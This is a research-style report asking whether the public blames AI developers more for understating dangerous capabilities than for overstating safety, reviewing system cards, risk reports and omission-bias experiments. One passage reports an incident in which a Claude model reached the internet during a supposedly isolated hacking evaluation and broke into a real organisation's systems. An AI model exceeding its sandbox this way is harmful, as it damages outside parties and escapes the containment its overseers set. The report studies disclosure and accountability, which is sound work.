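# Are AI developers judged more harshly for understating dangerous capabilities than for overstating safety?

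## What AI developers disclose, and what the omission–commission asymmetry is

The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish the main accounts of how dangerous those models are. They test each model for dangerous capabilities, meaning things it can do that could contribute to serious harm, such as finding software flaws to attack, and report the results along with the safeguards they have added. A developer can mislead readers of these reports by understating what the model can do or by overstating how well it is protected. The best-known psychological finding relevant to how people judge the two is the omission–commission asymmetry, which is the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. No known study has directly asked participants to compare the two in AI developers, so any answer is an inference from experiments on other subjects,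 the law, and the public disputes over AI safety reports in 2025 and 2026.

### System cards, risk reports and incident reports

Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with tighter and looser safeguards, is more than 200 pages long and covers topics from biological weapons to math benchmark scores. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests, and outside testers also contributed, including METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

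The raw results need a lot of interpretation, which the developer also provides. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. On a test of designing DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene synthesis companies, it met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it a zero.

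A risk report is a periodic argument about how much risk a developer's models pose collectively. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic considered four routes to catastrophe: sabotage by its own models, runaway automation of research, known chemical or biological weapons, and novel ones. It rated the overall risk of each, from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons. The report also covers models that Anthropic runs only internally, and protections such as its defences against model theft.

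Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, calls for a new risk report every three to six months. In-house experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and then the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. The company may redact passages to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text.

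Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model able to automate AI research on a large scale and is too heavily redacted for an outside reader to judge its conclusion, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, requests it. METR did review one section of the February report, with access to non-public material. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR was criticizing the argument, and the claim could still be right. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomed risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

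An incident report is an account of a specific event in which a model caused harm or nearly did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is a voluntary one. After its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar event, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a hacking exercise that should have had no internet connection, and broke into a real organisation's systems. The report traces the open connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, describes each intrusion and lists the changes Anthropic planned. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything, so if it had not disclosed the incidents, quite possibly nobody would have known there was something to blame it for.

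California now requires some of these reports. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The statute, in the copy that Counsel Stack hosts, asks for four things:

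- the date
- the reasons the event qualifies
- a short and plain description
- whether the event involved internal use of the model

CalMatters (2025) reported that developers' incident reports go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets redacted, and are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce a report on the incidents it receives. For now, a detailed incident report that the public can read is usually one the developer chose to publish.

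Outsiders can check only part of what the documents contain. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* explains that SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far third parties took part in their risk assessments. But researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula compared an earlier Anthropic card with others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes this to in-house testing software, large computing budgets and model settings that the public cannot use, and describes similar practices across the industry.

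It is even harder to check what a developer leaves out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote that Anthropic's August 2026 report improved his opinion of the company, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers mostly have to presume one way or the other, because developers also drop tests for legitimate reasons. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA screening test because it doubts that the scores help much in predicting whether the designs would work. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would leave out two tests of how well a monitor can read the model's reasoning. The model had done worse on both, and OpenAI thought that faulty grading explained much of the drop. Both companies disclosed their plans, but a later card without those tests will look just like one from which a developer has cut an alarming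 result.

### What a danger threshold does

A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, the company commits to filtering conversations as they happen, vetting users who want an exemption from the filters, paying people who find ways around them, and tightening security against theft.

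OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly inside the company, monitoring everything it does there, and requiring it to pass an alignment test before staff may use it.

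A developer that reports a model as "below our threshold" therefore doesn't have to apply the protections that would otherwise follow, though it can still choose to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment, but restricted access to some of the model's biology skills anyway.

Developers acknowledge that the finding is also a judgment call. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in cybersecurity without being certain that it was, because the model had met the company's warning levels on all three of its cyber tests and OpenAI could not rule it out. The company added that test results are a lower bound on capability, because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research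 was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments more subjective than it would like.

A developer can be wrong about a threshold in good faith, which matters for blame. "Denial" is best kept for cases where the developer's own evidence contradicts what it publishes. A developer that treats a model as dangerous out of caution, and tells readers so, is not exaggerating.

### Omission, commission and omission bias

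A commission is doing something, and an omission is failing to do something, usually something one could have done. Suppose a stranger reaches a fork in a path after dark, and a walker who wants the stranger to get hurt knows that the footbridge on the left-hand path has collapsed. The walker might point the stranger to the left or, if the stranger is already heading left, say nothing. The stranger falls in both cases, but many people will still think the pointing is worse than the silence.

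Omission bias, or the omission–commission asymmetry, is the tendency to judge harm from an omission as less wrong than equal harm from an act. Its size varies between experiments. The word "bias" suggests a mistake, but some moral philosophers hold that doing harm really is worse than allowing it. Predictions about blame don't depend on who is right, but they do require comparing an omission and an act with the same knowledge, intention and outcome, and real disclosures seldom match on all three.

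### Five ways to misdescribe one model

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it completes 60% of a set of hazardous tasks and that its safeguards block 90% of misuse attempts. The developer's policy sets the danger threshold at 50% of the tasks, so the model is over it. An accurate system card would include all of this. The developer could depart from it in at least five ways.

| Misstatement | What the developer publishes | Act or omission | Direction of the error |
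|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | A card without the hazardous-task test | Omission | Understates capability |
| Denial | "The model is below our threshold" | Act | Understates capability |
| False reassurance | "Our safeguards block 99% of misuse attempts" | Act | Overstates safety |
| Exaggeration | "The model completes nearly all the hazardous tasks" | Act | Overstates capability |
| Half-truth | Accurate results, from the easier tasks only | Both: an act in what it reports, an omission in what it leaves out | Understates capability |

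A system card can tell a half-truth by leaving out results. Suppose a new model does about as well as the previous one on easier tasks, and all its gains are on harder tasks. A card that reports only the results on easier tasks contains no false sentence, but its readers will conclude that little has changed. People disagree about whether real system cards mislead in this way.

Every row except exaggeration leaves readers thinking the model is less dangerous than it is, but the sizes of the errors differ. Out of 1,000 misuse attempts, 100 get past the safeguards, while a reader who believes the 99% figure expects 10. A reader who believes the denial thinks the model completes fewer than half of the tasks, when it completes 60%. The second error is numerically smaller, but it may do more harm if the developer then skips the protections that the threshold would have triggered. Anyone who asks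 people to compare the two statements has to hold the resulting harm equal, or the answers will partly reflect the difference in harm.

The larger difficulty is in the third column. A developer can understate a capability by omission (silence), by an act (denial), or by a half-truth, which falls somewhere in between. Overstating safety is nearly always an act, typically a false statement, because someone has to make the claim. An exception would be a developer that truthfully reports that its safeguards block 99% of attempts, later learns that the figure has fallen to 90%, and does not correct the old number.

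Omission bias, taken at face value, does not support the suggestion in this report's question that developers get more blame for understating dangerous capabilities than for overstating safety. If a developer understates the danger by staying silent, that is an omission, while overstating safety is an act, so people who show omission bias will blame the silent developer less. If the developer understates the danger by denying it, both misstatements are acts, and omission bias predicts no difference in blame. Any difference would have to come from something else, such as how much harm people expect or what they think the developer was trying to do.

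There are three main positions on how people judge such cases. The first is that people blame a developer less for leaving out a dangerous result than for giving a false reassurance, because they judge silence leniently. The second is that they blame a developer more for hiding a danger than for overstating safety, because they judge concealment severely. The third is that a duty to disclose removes the difference, so people blame a developer who is required to report a result as much for withholding it as for misstating it.

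## The case that silence is judged more leniently than false reassurance

The view that people blame a developer less for silence than for false reassurance rests on experiments going back to 1991. In these experiments, psychologists try to keep the harm, knowledge and motive the same and vary only whether someone acts. None involves a company that publishes safety reports, but several compare lying with saying nothing, and in most of those, people judged lying more harshly.

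### The founding experiments

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about John, who will play the tennis professional Ivan Lendl in the final of a tournament. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the house salad dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing, knowing that a warning would have changed Ivan's mind. In both endings, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins. The students rated John's morality in each ending from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100 (as immoral as possible in the situation) and explained their ratings in writing.

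Thirty-seven participants, or 65%, rated John's silence as less bad than his recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. Asked to imagine sitting on the jury after Ivan sued, 34 participants wanted John to pay more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet, and none wanted the opposite.

The students also read a story that is closer to a disclosure problem. Ellen sees a car accident and knows that Lyle, who lives in her town, caused it by failing to stop. She doesn't want him punished, so she either tells the police that the other driver, Peter, failed to stop, or tells them nothing. Of the students, 39 (68%) rated the silence as less bad than the lie, and none rated it as worse. Much like a developer with an alarming test result, Ellen has a fact that other people need and a reason to keep it from them, and she can do that by lying or by saying nothing. One difference is that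 people expect developers to publish regular reports.

Acting can suggest a stronger wish to do harm than staying silent does, so the students may have been responding to intention. Spranca and colleagues therefore rewrote the endings for 36 new participants. In the new versions, John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it, and Ellen is about to lie when she hears the police blame Peter anyway. In each story, 33 of the 36 judged the intention to be the same in both endings. Of those 33, 10 still thought John's recommendation was more immoral than his silence, and 5 thought the same of Ellen's lie. So the bias persisted when people judged the intentions equal, but in a much smaller share of them. The rewritten stories also left out how things turned out, among other changes, so intention may not explain the whole drop.

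All these participants compared the endings side by side, whereas someone who reads a news story about an AI developer usually sees one case. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) reran the original stories with 313 Americans and showed each person only one ending per story. People still rated the acts as more immoral than the omissions. The effect size, d, is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person. It was 0.45 for the tennis story and 0.47 for the witness story. By the replicators' rough conversion, the original effects were 1.21 and 1.46, so the asymmetry looks much smaller when people judge a single case.

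In the endings where John won, participants rated his immorality at about 64 out of 100 on average when he kept quiet, 73 when he recommended the dressing before Ivan had chosen, and 82 when he talked Ivan out of a safe choice. By analogy, people might blame a developer more for publishing a false figure that leads readers to drop a justified worry than for publishing one that confirms what they already believed.

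The witness story supports this position less well. When the police fined the innocent driver, the lie was rated only about 6 points worse than the silence (80 against 73). When they fined the right driver, the gap was 18 points (75 against 57). Jamison and colleagues think the act–omission difference probably doesn't depend on the outcome, and the statistical evidence that it does is weak. But if the pattern is real, people are less forgiving of silence once someone has been hurt, which is also when disputes over AI disclosures would be most heated.

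### How large the effect is

The best single estimate comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average effect of g = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). Hedges' g is nearly the same measure as d, but corrects for small samples.

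In the replication, ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points on the 100-point scale, so an effect of 0.45 would be a gap of about 11 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who judged the act would give a harsher rating than a randomly chosen person who judged the omission about 62% of the time. With no effect, that figure would be 50%, and the ends of the confidence interval correspond to roughly 54% and 71%. The tendency is real but modest, and other facts about a case could easily outweigh it.

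Yeung and colleagues found stronger effects for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, such as whether to vaccinate a child. The effect for blame is therefore probably somewhat above 0.45. However, journals tend to prefer striking results, which inflates the average effect in published work. Tests for this publication bias gave mixed results, and the effect remained after most of the corrections for it.

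I would put more weight on the direction than on the number.

An earlier version of the analysis, Yeung, Yay and Feldman's poster *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, reported an average of 0.80, apparently from the same 21 samples, so the estimate depends on how it is calculated. The poster also attributed about 94% of the variation in results to differences between the studies rather than to chance, and some studies found almost no effect or the opposite one. Because the studies disagree this much, their average is a weak guide to the size of the effect in a new setting.

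People tend to judge omissions less harshly than actions across very different subjects. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, had 151 students rate twelve offences, among them theft, cheating in an exam, littering and letting someone fall from a ladder. The students rated the omission as less wrong in eleven, and their ratings for the twelfth, marijuana use, leaned the same way. Tahamata and Tseng (2025) found the same bias in a widely used set of moral stories that other researchers had written to study something else.

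In the twelve-offence experiment, the effect appeared for every offence when students judged the omissions first, but for only eight when they judged the acts first. Someone who has just condemned one developer for a false claim may therefore be less forgiving of another developer's silence.

### Lying and keeping quiet

According to Kobe University, Hajimu Hayashi and Nanaka Mizuta (2021) compared how 154 schoolchildren, aged 8–9 and 11–12, and 80 adults judged spoken lies and deceptive silence. In one pair of stories, a girl scatters trash over the classroom floor and plans to deny it if the teacher asks. She then either says it wasn't her or says nothing. Participants rated both versions from very good to very bad, and every age group judged the spoken lie worse in every scenario.

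In adults, the gap was larger when the lie protected the liar than when it protected a classmate. This suggests a larger than average gap for a developer that hides a result to protect its own sales. The adults' gap was also larger when the lie covered up a deliberate misdeed than when it covered up an accident. A dangerous capability that nobody was aiming for is more like an accident, which suggests a smaller gap.

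People also seem less willing to call silence a lie than a false statement. *Lying by Omission* (Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which Mary and Bob own a paint shop. Mary asks Bob to tell her when the lime-green paint runs low, but Bob doesn't want to restock it. When it runs low, he either says nothing or tells her they have plenty. Asked simply whether Bob lied, 58% of participants said yes when he stayed silent and 92% when he made the false statement.

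The researchers suspected that some people had called the silence a lie just to express disapproval. So they let new participants tick as many descriptions as they liked: that Bob withheld information, told Mary they had enough, lied to her, or misled her. Given these options, hardly anyone called the silence a lie.

| Story | How participants answered | Called silence a lie | Called the false statement a lie |
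|---|---|---|---|
| Lime-green paint runs low | Yes or no | 58% | 92% |
| Lime-green paint runs low | Tick all that apply | 6% | 83% |
| Hardware shop's paint runs low | Tick all that apply | 14% | 91% |
| Hardware shop's paint tests positive for toxins | Tick all that apply | 25% | 96% |
| Six varied stories | Tick all that apply | 15% | 87% |

The toxic paint is the nearest thing in this literature to an AI developer's problem. Bob has a test result that shows a danger, his partner has asked for it, and he either keeps quiet or tells her that the tests show the paint is safe. Even here only a quarter of participants called the silence a lie. (Bob's responsibilities matter as well: in another version, 85% called his silence a lie after he had explicitly agreed to keep Mary informed.)

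These experiments measured which words people use, not how much they blame. Nobody asked participants how wrong Bob's conduct was, and someone could tick "withheld information" and still think that hiding a toxin test is monstrous. The toxic paint story also can't separate denial from false reassurance, because "the paint is safe" is both. The results support a narrower conclusion, that a critic who says a developer lied will get wide agreement if the developer published a false figure, and much less if it left out a true one.

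### Why people might excuse silence

Whether any of this carries over to a company with test results on file depends on why people are lenient in the first place.

One explanation is that omissions seem less like causes. In Spranca and colleagues' tennis story, 26 students showed the bias and gave clear answers about causation. Of these, 22 said that John had a larger causal role when he recommended the dressing, and that this justified their harsher rating. Cushman and Young (2011) suggest that many patterns in moral judgment come from nonmoral judgments about who caused what and who intended it.

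An omission seems less like a cause partly because the harm would have happened even if the person had not been there. Spranca and colleagues tested this with a soldier who wants to miss a radio message. In one ending, the antenna points the wrong way and he leaves it. In another, he is blocking the antenna with his body and doesn't move. Both are omissions, but 14 of 27 participants thought it was worse not to move, and none thought the reverse.

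An AI developer is more like the soldier who stands in the way, because it created the danger by building and releasing the model. So the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway mostly fails. The causal explanation still holds in a weaker form, because a false figure directly misleads readers, while readers of a model card that omits a test partly mislead themselves by assuming that nothing is wrong.

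People may also judge silence more leniently because it gives weaker evidence of intent. In the replication, where participants could not compare endings, they saw less intent to harm in the silent characters, with effects of 0.28 for John and 0.58 for Ellen. Jamison and colleagues also report a difference in perceived causation, but they asked whether the character understood that the behavior would affect the victim, which sounds more like a question about knowledge.

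A company's results on file can establish what it knew, but not why it left something out. It might have thought the test was a bad one, which is roughly the reason Anthropic gave for planning to retire its DNA screening test. Apart from a typing error, it is harder to find an innocent explanation for writing that safeguards block 99% of misuse attempts when the results on file show 90%. This explanation therefore applies reasonably well to companies, until someone finds a message that states the motive.

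Deniability is the weakest explanation for this leniency. DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban proposed in *The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011) that people go easy on omissions because omissions leave little evidence, and accusing someone is risky unless others will back the accusation. They tested this by giving a person who could have rescued a victim a button that plainly had no effect on the victim, but pressing it proved that the person had made a choice. Participants judged someone who pressed it instead of helping as harshly as someone who directly caused the death. In *Fun With Causality and Morality*, a plain-language account of the experiment, the bystander who does nothing gets only a few years in jail.

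A company leaves a lot of evidence of its choices. Someone drafts the system card, someone cuts the section on hazardous tasks, and someone approves the final version. Cutting that section is fairly similar to pressing the useless button. If people judge omissions more leniently because they are deniable, a silent developer should be judged leniently only until that evidence becomes public.

Finally, Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020) argue in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* that harm through action looks like a bigger departure from the norm than harm through inaction. For a developer, the norm depends on what its competitors do. If they all publish the results of a certain test, withholding them is unusual, and the leniency toward silence could shrink or disappear even without a formal duty to report.

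### People who see no difference

A typical person's gap may differ from the 11-point average. In the founding experiment, about a third of the students did not show the bias. Those who distinguished between acts and omissions rated them 27.6 points apart on average, with gaps ranging from 1 to 70 points.

A similar split appears when real money is at stake. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, had 210 people play a game in groups of five. In one version, a player could press a red button to gain 40 units of the game's currency, which cost a victim 120. Two other players could then press green buttons to undo the loss, at a cost of 40 between them. If the harm went ahead, a bystander could propose fines for the player who had pressed red and for those who had refused to press green. The victim accepted or rejected the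 proposal, and the bystander and victim shared the cost of imposing the fines. Another version had two red buttons and one green one.

Bystanders fined acts more heavily than omissions on average. But in about 35% of cases they proposed to fine both kinds of player. They proposed to fine only those who had acted in 11% to 15% of cases, only those who had failed to help in 5%, and nobody in the rest. Handfield and colleagues write that the willingness to punish omissions was "much higher than our prior expectations".

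51% of players thought it was fairer to punish the act, 19% thought it was fairer to punish the omission, and 30% thought the two were equally fair or unfair to punish. The players who favored punishing acts accounted for most of the difference in fines. Since players gave their opinions after the game, the experiment can't show whether those opinions came before the fines.

The omitters in this game were also unusually sympathetic because they had not created the problem and would have had to pay to fix it. A developer that stays silent about its own model has less of an excuse, so a larger share of people may well treat its silence and a false statement alike.

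Attitudes to doctors are similarly split. In *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine*, 41.5% of respondents thought giving patients false information was worse than misleading them with true but incomplete information, 16% thought the half-truth was worse, and 42.5% thought the two were morally equivalent. But when asked about specific medical situations, many respondents accepted partial disclosure in some cases and very few accepted outright lying, so some of those who considered the two morally equivalent evidently still treated them differently in practice.

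### The prediction for the invented developer

Suppose two companies each build the invented model described earlier, whose safeguards block 90% of misuse attempts. Company A leaves the hazardous-task test out of its system card. Company B reports that test accurately but says its safeguards block 99%. Both know the true figures, both want to avoid bad publicity, and each misstatement leads to the same amount of harm.

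If people judge silence more leniently, they will blame company B more. If separate groups rate the two companies on a 100-point scale, and their ratings vary as much as those in the replication, the best guess is a gap of about 11 points, though anything from about 3 to 19 would fit the meta-analysis. At least a third of people should see no difference, and at most about a fifth should think company A is worse. The gap should be wider if the same people judge both companies. It should narrow, and perhaps disappear, if they also read the email in which company A's staff agree to cut the test.

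## The case that hiding something is judged more harshly than boasting

Readers who have seen that email know that company A's staff hid something rather than just keeping quiet. Cases like this are the starting point for the view that people judge concealment harshly, and more harshly than boasting. Much less research supports this view than supports the claim that people judge silence leniently, and most of the direct evidence comes from a single experiment about a health insurer.

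### An insurer that lied about using AI

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, studied how consumers respond when a company misrepresents its use of AI. They modelled the term on "greenwashing" and use it for false claims that either exaggerate or conceal AI use. A company might boast about AI it doesn't have, to impress customers and investors, or falsely deny using AI because many people distrust decisions made by algorithms.

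In the study, a representative US sample of 401 people were asked to imagine shopping for health insurance online. The first screen showed a fictitious insurer, PWXL, which claimed either that it used AI to provide its services or that it didn't. On the next screen, a few months had passed and the participant had fallen ill. PWXL had covered most of the costs, but less than the participant expected. The participant then learned whether PWXL had used AI to calculate the coverage.

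Each participant saw one of the four combinations, with about 100 people per combination. The shortfall in coverage was the same every time, so the experiment held the harm equal. Participants then used scales from 1 to 7 to rate their attitude to PWXL, how likely they would be to renew the policy, and how much they agreed with five statements about betrayal, such as "I felt lied to".

| What PWXL claimed | What PWXL did | Label | Attitude | Likelihood of renewing | Felt betrayal |
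|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | Honest non-use | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |
| AI | AI | Honest use | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| AI | No AI | Boasting | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| No AI | AI | Denial | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared each lie with the honest version of the same claim. The insurer that falsely denied using AI scored 1.27 points lower on attitude than the one that truthfully denied it, a large effect (d = 0.97). The insurer that falsely claimed to use AI scored only 0.05 points lower than the one that truthfully claimed it, a difference well within what chance could produce. Willingness to renew followed the same pattern, with d = 0.78 for the false denial and no detectable effect for the false claim.

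They had predicted this. They argued that AI is so common in advertising that consumers expect companies to exaggerate, and can easily think of ordinary commercial reasons for doing it, such as keeping up with competitors. It is harder to think of an innocent reason for hiding AI, so people suspect that the company is covering something up. If that is right, the same could apply to AI developers. Readers probably expect them to boast about what their models can do, and some critics accuse them of exaggerating even the dangers, so a developer that played down a capability might look especially suspicious.

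The betrayal ratings fit this explanation. Felt betrayal was 1.14 points higher after a false denial than after a true one (d = 0.85), but only 0.14 points higher after a false boast than after a true claim. In Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's statistical model, using AI lowered people's attitudes through betrayal only if the insurer had denied using it. Their estimates imply that betrayal accounts for about half of the 1.27-point gap in attitude.

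That kind of analysis can't show that betrayal caused the dislike, though. The same people gave both ratings, and someone who already disliked PWXL might be quicker to agree that it had cheated them. Betrayal scores were also high for companies that had told the truth. Participants whose insurer honestly said it used AI still averaged 5.06 on a scale that included feeling lied to, so the scale probably measured anger about the medical bill as well as about deception.

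The part of the explanation about expectations went untested. Nobody asked participants how often they thought companies exaggerate their use of AI, or why they thought PWXL had lied. One of the betrayal statements, that the insurer intended to take advantage of the customer, is about motive, but participants could agree with it whether they thought the company was covering something up or was just greedy.

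### Comparing the two lies with each other

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla found a large effect for denial and none for boasting, but they don't report a test of whether people think worse of a company that denies than of one that boasts. The published means, standard deviations and group sizes are enough to calculate one.

The boasting insurer scored 2.44 on attitude and the denying insurer scored 2.12, a difference of 0.32. With standard deviations of 1.28 and 1.24 and 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(1.28²/100 + 1.24²/100), or about 0.18. Dividing 0.32 by the standard error gives t ≈ 1.8 and p ≈ 0.07. If people on average felt the same about the two insurers, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time.

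| Measure | Boasting | Denial | Difference | t | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 2.44 | 2.12 | 0.32 | 1.8 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood of renewing | 2.22 | 1.95 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Felt betrayal | 5.20 | 5.51 | 0.31 | 1.7 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Denial did worse on all three measures, but none of the differences reaches the usual threshold of p = 0.05. The three results also aren't independent evidence, because they come from the same people and the measures are strongly correlated (0.73 between attitude and likelihood of renewing). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in attitude runs from −0.03 to 0.67, which is compatible with either no difference or a moderate one.

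If the true effect is about 0.25, a randomly chosen person who judged the denial would be harsher than a randomly chosen person who judged the boast about 57% of the time. That effect is smaller than the average of 0.45 that the meta-analysis found for leniency toward omissions. A study would need far more than 100 people per group to settle whether people judge the denial more harshly than the boast.

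Most of the asymmetry that Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla found comes from the honest insurers. The insurer that denied using AI scored 1.27 points below its honest counterpart, while the one that boasted of using AI scored 0.05 below its own, a gap of 1.22 points. Only 0.32 of that gap is the difference between the two liars. The other 0.90 is the difference between their honest counterparts, because people liked the denier's, which did without AI, much more than the boaster's, which used it.

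### What the truth would have cost

Another way to compare the lies is to measure each against telling the truth about the same facts. This seems closer to the choice a real company has, because the facts are mostly fixed by the time it describes itself. For an insurer that doesn't use AI, the honest alternative to boasting is to say that it doesn't.

The ranking reverses on that comparison. The insurer without AI scored 3.39 when it told the truth and 2.44 when it boasted, a drop of 0.95 points. The insurer with AI scored 2.49 when it told the truth and 2.12 when it denied having AI, a drop of 0.37. Boasting also reduced the likelihood of renewing more than denial did (by 0.84 points versus 0.09) and increased felt betrayal more (by 0.83 versus 0.45).

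The evidence for this reversal is, if anything, a little stronger than the evidence that people like the denier less than the boaster. The damage from the two lies differs by 0.58 points on attitude (p ≈ 0.03) and by 0.75 on renewal (p ≈ 0.01), though the difference for betrayal could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.16). An AI developer writing a system card has already run the tests, so its facts are fixed too. So someone predicting which lie damages a developer more, compared with honesty, could cite this experiment for either answer.

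The reversal is weak evidence because the whole pattern has a simpler explanation. People may have disliked PWXL whenever it either used AI or claimed to. The three insurers with any connection to AI all scored between 2.12 and 2.49, and the one with none scored 3.39. If so, a false claim to use AI made no further difference because people already thought so little of an insurer that honestly used it, not because they forgave the boast.

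Some of the data suggest that a general dislike of AI doesn't explain the pattern. Participants had rated AI in general at 4.25 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla found no sign that the pattern depended on how much someone liked AI. But a person can be fairly relaxed about AI and still not want it to decide how much of their hospital bill an insurer will pay, and American press coverage had already linked insurers' algorithms to refused claims. Adjusting for general attitudes to AI or to the insurance industry doesn't remove a reaction to insurers using AI.

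Dislike of AI also can't explain everything. The insurer that used AI and denied it scored 0.37 points below the one that used AI and admitted it, and that gap is probably not chance (p ≈ 0.04). AI did the same job in both stories, so people seem to have held the false denial against the company. Boasting can't be tested the same way, because a company can't boast about AI without mentioning it. The drop from 3.39 to 2.44 might be a penalty for lying, for mentioning AI, or for both.

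Two features of the experiment make the lies even harder to compare. Average scores for three of the four insurers were close to the bottom of the scale, which left participants little room to rate one worse than another. The boast was also less clearly false than the denial. PWXL claimed to use AI in providing its services, and participants learned only that it hadn't used AI to calculate their coverage. An insurer that used AI to answer customers' emails could truthfully have made the same claim. When asked whether PWXL really used AI, 9 of the 100 people in the boasting group gave the wrong answer, compared with none of the 100 in the denial group. Part of the 0.32-point difference may come from people who weren't sure that the boast was a lie.

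### From an insurer's software to a dangerous capability

Both of PWXL's lies were explicit statements, so the experiment did not test omission bias. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla define deceptive denial broadly enough to include not mentioning AI at all, and they recommend that regulators treat failures to disclose as a form of deception. But no participant saw an insurer that stayed silent. A finding that people dislike denial is compatible with the earlier finding that they judge silence more leniently than a lie.

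Some evidence suggests that people dislike silence too. In the seven experiments of *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016), observers thought badly of people who chose to withhold information about themselves, because withholding it made them seem less trustworthy. Observers even preferred people who admitted to questionable behavior. This fits the idea that concealment makes people suspicious, but the experiments compared silence with candor, so they don't show that silence is judged more harshly than lying. The observers also knew that the person had chosen to withhold something. Someone reading a system card without a hazardous-task test usually doesn't know that, and would suspect the worst only once the omission came to light.

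The subject matter also differs. Using AI to calculate coverage is a business practice that some customers dislike, and people might be angrier about a developer hiding a dangerous capability than PWXL's customers were. The denial story does resemble the AI case in one respect, because what PWXL hid also caused the disappointing result, whereas AI had nothing to do with the shortfall in the boasting story. Similarly, if a developer denies that its model can find software flaws and someone then uses the model to attack a hospital, the developer has hidden the cause of the harm.

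The larger problem is that boasting is the wrong comparison for overstating safety. A company that boasts about AI claims more capability than it has, and the equivalent for a developer is exaggerating what its models can do. Overstating safety misleads readers in the opposite direction, by making them less worried than they should be.

Suppose company C builds the same model and publishes the denial, "the model is below our threshold", while company D claims that the model completes nearly all the hazardous tasks. The insurer experiment gives a weak reason to expect that people will think slightly worse of C than of D. It gives no clear prediction for company B, because B's false 99% figure both praises the company and hides a danger, so it has something in common with each of PWXL's lies.

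The two halves of Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's explanation therefore lead to different predictions about B. People might forgive B's claim as the usual marketing if they forgive boasting because they expect companies to praise themselves. But if they condemn denial because they suspect a bad motive for hiding things, they should condemn B too, since the false figure hides how much misuse gets through. The second seems more likely when readers rely on the figure for their safety, but that is a guess the experiment didn't test.

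The participants' ratings also differ from what people usually mean by blame. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla treat attitudes and purchase intentions as moral judgments, and one of the scales did run from "bad" to "good". But nobody asked the participants how wrong the lie was or what punishment it deserved. A customer might refuse to renew with an insurer because its cover is poor, without thinking any less of its honesty.

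### Betrayal by products that should protect people

If people judge harshly because they feel betrayed, other causes of that feeling matter too. Research on safety products suggests one that complicates the view that hiding something is worse than overstating safety.

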